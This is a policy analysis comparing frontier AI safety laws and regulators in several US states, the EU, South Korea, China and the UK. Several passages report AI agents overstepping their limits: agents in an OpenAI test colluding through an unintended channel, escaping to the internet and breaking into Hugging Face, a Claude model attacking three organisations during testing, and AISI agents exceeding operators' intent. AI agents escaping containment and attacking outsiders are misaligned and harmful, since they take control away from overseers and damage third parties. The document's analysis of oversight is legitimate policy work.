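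| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, for some safety staff | No | Yes |
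| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Main agencies | OES and the Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |

New York's law is distinctive because it creates a new office that, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), has the power to write detailed rules. The office could, for example, specify what an incident report must contain without going back to the legislature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the law has no whistleblower protection. This is a weakness in a disclosure law, because employees are often the only people who can tell the state that a company's report left something out.

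The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This position is notable for a think tank that is usually wary of regulation. The argument supports requiring companies to disclose what they do, but it doesn't show that the disclosures will be good enough to base later rules on.

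### The first year in California

SB 53's first year has produced little public data. Companies post their frameworks on their own websites and don't have to register under the law, so anyone who wants to count the frameworks must first work out which developers the law covers. Outsiders will have no official count of incidents or whistleblower reports until 2027, when the state begins publishing yearly summaries of both with names removed. Newsom cited no fines or lawsuits under SB 53 when he gave his reasons for strengthening it in September 2026.

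The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment. They see SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it produces information that governments can use to make later policies. In November 2026 they listed basic matters that California still had to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to receive more information about serious incidents. The study is sympathetic to the approach, which some of its contributors helped to design. Since finishing their work on the study, one writer has joined OES, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The contributors therefore have unusual practical knowledge but less distance from the people they advise.

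A breach in July 2026 was the law's hardest test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that would normally block dangerous activity. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), the agents were meant to stay isolated from one another but found an unintended way to communicate. They then worked together to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

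It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report this incident under SB 53. The loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury, so it doesn't cover a break-in at another company. The deception category might apply, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. So a law written largely because people feared loss of control may not have covered the best-known case of agents escaping their developer's control.

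*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that other developers then searched their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. SB 53's reporting duty had applied for half a year by then, but it apparently had not prompted companies to look before a public scandal did. This is the most useful evidence from the first year because it reveals a flaw in the duty's design. The 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report.

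Newsom changed course in September. SB 1047 had included a compulsory "kill switch", and *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he now asked officials how California could require one. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) also asked them to consider widening the definition of a critical incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Evidence about present systems therefore reached rule-makers within about two months, but the evidence that moved them had come out in public rather than through the confidential channel the law had created.

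### What incident reports can measure

Incident reports are good at establishing that something can happen. One credible account of agents cooperating to break out of a test is enough to refute the claim that they can't. Measuring how often it happens is much harder. Suppose that N incidents occur in a year, that companies detect a share d of them, that a share q of those meet the legal definition, and that companies report a share r of those that qualify. The state then receives

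reports = N × d × q × r.

With invented figures of 40 incidents, d = 0.5, q = 0.25 and r = 0.8, the state receives four reports. If there are 30 incidents the next year and companies detect all of them, reports rise to six, although incidents have fallen by a quarter. If the state had widened its definition so that q was 0.75, reports in the first year would have tripled to 12 with no change in the danger. An official who read only the yearly totals could mistake better monitoring or a new definition for a growing hazard.

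The incident reports supply little of the missing evidence. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists four items that each report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. An emergency office can decide whether to act from these items, but a researcher would also need to know how long the incident went unnoticed, who noticed it, which safeguards were on, and how much the company was using the model. Without usage figures, nobody can tell whether a company with twice as many incidents is careless or runs twice as many agents. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for such details.

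Confidentiality limits who can learn from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other suitable state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That list does not include independent researchers. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the escape, and companies write more candidly when rivals won't read the reports. The state could still let approved researchers study the full reports under strict conditions, much as statistical agencies let economists study individual tax records. Narayan makes the smaller proposal that states share reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

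Matias and Zhang see a larger gap in laws that place duties only on frontier developers. Such laws would miss most incidents involving AI models that anyone can download, because the person running one is usually neither a large company nor the model's developer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that these models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. California's public reporting channel provides a small part of this, but people harmed by an agent often won't know which model it ran on.

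SB 53 also doesn't define "internal use", which Inside Global Tech suggests might refer to updates or modifications of a model. The Hugging Face breach suggests a broader reading, because the danger came from running an unreleased model in a test. A quarterly summary would have come too late to prevent the breach. If a company files on 1 April and gives a new model wide access the next day, the state may not hear about the added risk until July.

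### Who checks the companies' answers?

Under SB 53, each company picks its own tests and thresholds, so two companies can comply in full and still publish results that nobody can compare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law gives California no systematic way to check whether companies keep to their own frameworks. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the embarrassment of a false statement probably deters the biggest companies more than the fine does.

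Illinois's remedy is to require developers to have their compliance audited every year from 2028. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says developers will publish redacted versions of the audit reports. These audits can catch a company that never ran a test it promised, but they are less useful when a company promised only easy tests and ran them all. Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor may also be lenient to keep the client, a familiar problem in financial accounting.

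California's new verification laws, which Newsom signed in September 2026, also cover auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria and until December 2027 to set up the register. It also raised the question of whether certified assessors should work inside the laboratories, where they could watch tests rather than read about them afterwards. A bill to require a similar arrangement followed in December, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

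On-site assessors could have made a difference in July by asking why agents with no safeguards were running on a network from which they could reach the internet. They would also help with the detection problem, because a company can't report fewer incidents by looking less carefully if someone else is looking too. But assessors who spend years in one laboratory may come to share its assumptions, so California would need to rotate them or have others review their work.

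In November officials recommended going further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announces proposals for the state to set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. Common standards would make companies' results comparable. They could also lock in today's immature tests, which the American Enterprise Institute's argument for transparency is meant to avoid. Requiring a few shared tests in addition to each company's own would let researchers compare results while leaving room for better methods.

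Government staff still have to read all this material. OES mainly prepares for emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires, and evaluating an AI company's technical risk assessment takes different skills. New York has created a specialist office to do this. In Illinois, large developers will pay fees to cover the cost of running the law, according to the Daily Herald. Fees can pay for more staff, but AI experts will still be hard to recruit.

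### Do different state laws add costs without adding evidence?

Critics object that every extra state law adds work for companies and gives the public little new information. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (2026), argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The economist Patrick McLaughlin, in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares such a patchwork to the many tolls that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine.

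So far the three laws resemble one another more than this comparison suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in practice, a national standard. A company can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. The large developers these laws target can also afford the paperwork far more easily than a start-up could.

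All three laws also let officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of a state one. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. These provisions help only if such a federal rule exists, and they don't let a filing in one state count in another.

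The objection is stronger for the data. If California, New York and Illinois each receive a report of the same breach and remove the names before publishing their summaries, a researcher adding up the totals will count it three times. The totals also won't be comparable if the states define incidents differently. A shared form and a common reference number for each incident would fix most of this at almost no cost to companies, and the states could agree on both before New York and Illinois start collecting reports.

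## What happens when one office both studies and enforces?

The European Union relies on specialists in its AI Office, part of the European Commission, to study the most capable models, supervise the companies that make them and prepare the Commission's decisions to fine a company or restrict a model. California's AI companies, by contrast, send their incident reports to an emergency office that mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

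### Rules for uses and rules for models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. The rules for uses depend on risk. They ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and set conditions for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies in those fields must check their data, keep records and let a person oversee the system. For many less risky systems, the main duty is openness, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

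The rules for models apply however a model is used. Every developer must document its model, and Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* explains that developers of models posing "systemic risk" have further duties. Under Article 55, they must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The long-term hazards fall almost entirely under the Act's rules for models. Its preamble lists help with making weapons, models that copy themselves and failures of human control as examples of systemic risk, alongside bias and disinformation. The rules for uses are poorly suited to the long-term hazards because they start from an intended purpose, and escape is not a purpose anyone intends for an AI agent.

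National authorities enforce most of the rules on how AI is used. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office enforces the bans and transparency duties for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For a company like OpenAI, the Office therefore supervises both the models and some of what the chatbot does.

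### The AI Office and its scientists

In June 2026, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can also hire outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts to model and test AI risks. They were worth about €9 million, a modest sum for work meant to last several years, and had separate lots for loss of control, weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation.

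Sixty independent scientists advise the Office. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, they serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, most work in universities, and no country may have more than three. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chairs the panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix.

The panel helps develop test methods and advises on which models pose systemic risk. It can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. MLex reported in August 2025 that the Commission was relying on these alerts to find possible violations during the year before it could enforce the rules itself. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Developers therefore had legal duties for ten months before there was a panel to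 warn of possible violations.

### From an alert to a fine

Suppose some panel members suspect that a model sold in the EU can copy itself out of its developer's data centre. Under the legal test on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been labelled a systemic-risk model. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

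Suspicion is a fairly low standard of evidence, but the procedure is more demanding. The panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex (2025), require at least a simple majority of members to back the alert, which means persuading 31 of 60 scientists who have other jobs.

The AI Office then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to investigate. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces stronger wording from the preamble, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a preamble does not create a duty. The Office can also open an investigation without an alert from the panel.

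If the Office goes ahead, it will usually first demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions a qualified alert as a particular reason to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for a model's source code, its weights and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This makes it harder for a company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

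The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, and can choose members of the scientific panel without a further call for applicants. A scientist who voted for the alert could therefore be appointed to test the model. That would save time, but one of the people who raised the suspicion would then be checking it. The Commission also has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the past year. This condition is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of candidates, since much of the experience of testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that build them.

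If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

The Commission can fine a developer only after separate proceedings and a finding that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules or defied a request. It sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing before deciding under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €300 million, far more than under California's law.

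All this could take many months. In an urgent case, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage. A hazard that nobody could have foreseen might not meet the first condition, since the developer may have done everything the law required.

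### What the code of practice requires

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a developer should run. That detail is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Office another adequate way of meeting its duties.

The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

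- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of control.

Among the possible sources of loss of control, the code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and AI that improves other AI.

A signatory must work out how each harm could come about, test its model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It also sets risk tiers in advance, usually by capability, and explains the safeguards each will require. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It must also estimate when its models will reach tiers they have not yet reached, so the compliance document includes a small amount of anticipatory research.

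Much of this came from the companies' own frontier safety frameworks, and the companies still choose the tiers. But signatories now send the Office their framework and, for each model they release, a report with the test results and their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators normally have to take part too. The Office's researchers therefore see material from several competing companies and can notice when one considers something safe that another does not.

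The code's reporting deadlines are also tighter than California's. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. They must report even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury.

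OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. None of the leading Chinese developers was on that first list, although their open-weight models are easy to obtain in Europe and developers have the same legal duties wherever they are based.

### The first cases

The Office opened its first investigation of a loss of control after companies disclosed incidents, and the panel had issued no public alert. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach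 from a company blog post.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. In September a spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first such threat over specific incidents. Both companies had meanwhile given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

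The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether each one affected the EU and explain what they had changed since. The first question matters most for research because it also covers breaches that did no damage, which researchers need to estimate how often containment fails.

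This is the best example so far of what the joint arrangement can do. People who study loss of control helped write the questions, and the companies could not simply decline to answer. The process took about three months from OpenAI's disclosure, and the Office had no enforcement powers for the first few weeks. But the answers are confidential, so researchers outside the Office and its panel may learn little from them.

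On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may be unable to punish either company. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers doubt it does. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue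 agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The exemption makes sense for most products. A regulator can wait until a toaster is on sale, because a toaster in a laboratory can't burn down a customer's house. But an AI agent with an internet connection can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, and the hazard of losing control may well first appear in the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the EU has put its experts and enforcers in one office but kept that office out of the laboratory, where both would be most useful. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that a company also failed to assess a related model it was already selling.

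### How quickly can the EU change its rules?

The Commission can update parts of the AI Act by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't need a full vote. It can change the compute threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk, and add high-risk uses within the fields the Act already lists, but a new ban needs ordinary legislation. Parliament and the member states' Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three more. Drafting and consultation come first, so a typical change would probably take most of a year.

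The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the bans and the list of high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and report on the whole Act by August 2029. Those dates are far off for a field in which companies have been rewriting their safety frameworks several times a year. The code of practice should be easier to update, because the AI Office can arrange a revision without going back to legislators, but the companies would have to accept the new text.

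Ordinary legislation can move faster than people expect when enough people want the change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament completed its first reading in mid-June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The amendments mostly gave companies more time. Gao reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

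The EU also used the Omnibus to respond to a present harm, banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Reports about Grok's images had caused an outcry at the start of that year. The EU thus needed less than a year to go from evidence to a rule in force for a harm that was well documented and widely condemned.

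The Office can already question OpenAI about loss of control, but because of the postponement, a person whom a biased program rejects for a job can't yet rely on the Act's high-risk rules. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The immediate causes of the postponement were practical. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would serve as their contact point. Critics who say that long-term worries draw attention away from present harms could cite the postponement, but moving the Office's 40 safety specialists to other work would have solved neither problem.

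### South Korea and China

South Korea and China also have both kinds of work, but neither gives them to a single office.

| | Who researches | Who enforces | How findings reach the enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office, its contractors and the scientific panel | AI Office for models; national authorities for most uses | Within the Office, and through the panel's advice and alerts |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT | The institute advises the ministry that oversees it |
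| China | State-backed laboratories, universities and institutes | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | Mainly through expert committees and technical standards |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it sets duties for sensitive uses, such as medical care and loan screening, and separate duties for the largest models. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The country's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics laboratory, studies risks and develops tests. The Act gives it a legal basis but no power over companies.

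Findings therefore only have to pass from an institute to the ministry above it. But the Act has no equivalent of the EU's qualified alert, so researchers have no formal way to record a warning and oblige officials to address it in front of others. The ministry's sanctions are also weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A developer that neglects its risk assessment faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The compute threshold is the same as California's, so it too can fail to cover capable models.

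China's binding rules deal mainly with content and security. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to pass a security assessment, register the service with the Cyberspace Administration and prevent illegal output. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which does not bind companies, names loss of human control among the risks of advanced AI. A national standards committee released it in September 2025, working under the Administration's guidance.

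Technical standards connect research to enforcement. Researchers from laboratories and companies help write them, and officials can then use a standard to decide whether a service may go on the market. This has worked for content because the committee could turn the aim into a test in which evaluators ask the model sample questions and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Nobody has an equally settled test for loss of control, so Chinese officials would still have to decide what a company must measure if they wanted to make that part of the framework binding.

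Some Chinese researchers want thresholds of this kind. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The report is not official policy, and the three researchers who led it acknowledge that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the EU's scientific panel, so ideas about loss of control can pass between Beijing and Brussels through someone who advises in both places, though the two governments have no joint procedure for acting on them.

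## What can a research institute without legal powers achieve?

AISI can't make a company hand over a model, repair a fault or delay a release, and the UK has relied mainly on companies' cooperation. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over the developers of the most capable models, and South Korea's ministry can at least order a developer to correct a neglected risk assessment.

### Who regulates AI in the UK

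British regulators each oversee AI within their own field. The ICO deals with personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with banks and insurers, Ofcom with online platforms, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. In 2023 the government gave them five shared principles, including fairness and transparency, but didn't put the principles into law or create an AI regulator. This approach is attractive because someone who already regulates medical devices can probably judge an AI diagnostic tool better than a general AI agency could.

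In May 2024 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the sector-based approach was right (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*). But they said the next government should be ready to pass a law if regulators' powers turned out to have gaps (Computer Weekly, *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*).

Two years later another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found such gaps. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused" and points out that no single body coordinates the regulators. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. The committee also objects that developers can pass legal liability on to the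 organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent risks.

A sector regulator usually deals with the organisation using a system. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers, the Financial Conduct Authority can act against the bank, though the fault may lie in a model that the bank bought and can't inspect. Sector regulation suits long-term hazards even less well, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory doesn't belong to any sector. AISI studies such hazards but has no authority over the companies that might cause them.

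### What AISI works on

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons rather than on bias or free speech.

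In practice AISI has kept studying accidents, including loss of control, although its new name suggests that it deals only with deliberate attackers. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) quotes the government's earlier definition of the term, which covered both accidental and deliberate harm. The name change mostly confirmed that bias and privacy are the regulators' responsibility.

According to its website, the AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though by September 2026 the minister for AI was writing from the Cabinet Office. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They track what new models can do, test them for risks to national security and public safety, and look for ways to reduce those risks.

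The last of these includes work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Some of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. In one approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers so that a person who couldn't solve the problem alone can judge which argument is sound. AISI also studies control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

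Much alignment research takes place outside AISI, which funds some of it. Its Alignment Project, announced in July 2025, began with about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of up to £1 million. A regulator could hardly justify spending its enforcement budget on such grants, because the research may take years to produce anything a company could use.

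### What companies get in return

AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary promises that leading developers made around the 2023 summit. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and that the MPs who investigated in 2024 asked the next government to identify any company that had refused.

When a company cooperates, it gives AISI early access to the model, sometimes with the usual safeguards turned off so testers can see what someone who bypassed them could do. AISI runs its evaluations, tries to break the safeguards and tells the company what it found. The company gets free testing by specialists and then decides what to fix.

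Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. That is substantial, but the count doesn't show how many the companies would have found themselves or how many they fixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a more informative figure. When its experts tested two models released six months apart, they needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests in the newer one. Developers deserve much of the credit for that improvement, and AISI still found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested.

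AISI may have had more lasting influence through Inspect, the testing software it published in 2024 for anyone to use. To build a test in Inspect, a researcher supplies a set of problems, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Another team can then run the same test on a different model and compare the results. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, although a British regulator could not have ordered them to.

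Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. AISI can also study open-weight models without anyone's permission, and has measured how far they lag behind closed ones.

AISI's October 2026 paper on best practice imposes no requirements, but such advice can still gain legal force indirectly, because a judge deciding whether a developer was negligent will want to know what careful developers do.

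Ministers use the findings too. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, cited AISI's tests as evidence that capabilities were advancing quickly. He also listed AISI among the organisations whose agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. AISI had disclosed its own incident, but companies that lend it unreleased models now have reason to ask how safely it runs them.

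### The access dispute of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

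A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that securing American systems first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have used it to find the flaws in their own systems, but AISI exists partly to give British defenders the same warning.

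Anthropic had already held back one model that month, announcing Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and saying it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the new models. If so, AISI lost the chance to find faults before the public could use the models.

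The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Neither company had yet commented when Reuters covered the reversal (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico reported on it.

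AISI lost access because the US government intervened, so the arrangement depends on Washington's goodwill as well as the companies'. The companies had not turned against outside testing, and Anthropic's chief executive was publicly asking governments to slow frontier AI development that same month.

It is less clear that a British law would have prevented the dispute. Parliament could require companies to let AISI test a model before selling it in the UK. That would cover a model such as Opus 5.5 if Anthropic wanted British customers, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. A company facing opposite demands from two governments might also release its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

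A legal duty to AISI would still have given the companies a better reason to decline the White House's request, which was not a legal order as far as the press reports show. But the two governments settled the matter in weeks, far faster than Parliament could have passed a law.

### Ten gaps in the law

Two days after the Telegraph's report, a cross-party group of MPs began taking evidence on AI safety. They heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about how they work with AISI.

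The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions on 18 November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The right-hand column below compares each gap with what AISI and the companies can do by agreement.

| Gap the committee identifies | What voluntary cooperation can do |
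|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | AISI can measure risks, but someone else must decide which are acceptable |
| No legal power to obtain models | Companies can grant access and withdraw it |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI can check claims about the models it receives |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | AISI can recommend good practice |
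| No required safety evidence before release | Companies choose what to show |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Companies choose what to disclose |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | AISI can only warn |
| Weak safeguards for releases that can't be undone | AISI can study published weights, but nobody can recall them |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Insufficient protection for whistleblowers | Companies can promise not to retaliate |

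The committee makes recommendations on each gap. On access, it is concerned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that action will follow if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A legal right of access would not solve that last problem, because a company could still release a model that AISI's testers had found dangerous. The committee therefore treats the missing power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap.

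A power to halt a model would be hard to use until the government had defined which risks are unacceptable. Without a definition, a company could challenge almost any order in court, and an official who expected to lose might not issue one. AISI's tests can help the government write the definition, but they can't determine how much danger the public should tolerate in return for a useful product.

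The committee says AISI is not a regulator, and that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. It also wants to protect and strengthen AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and its ability to recruit. Both points are reasons to give the new powers to ministers or a separate regulator, with AISI supplying evidence.

It adds that no single kind of law will be enough. Alongside targeted rules for known risks, it suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most relevant to long-term risks, because Parliament would not have to name each one in advance. British employers have had a similar general duty since 1974, to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors and courts work out what that means in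 each trade. Inspectors and courts applying such a duty to AI could start with AISI's paper on best practice.

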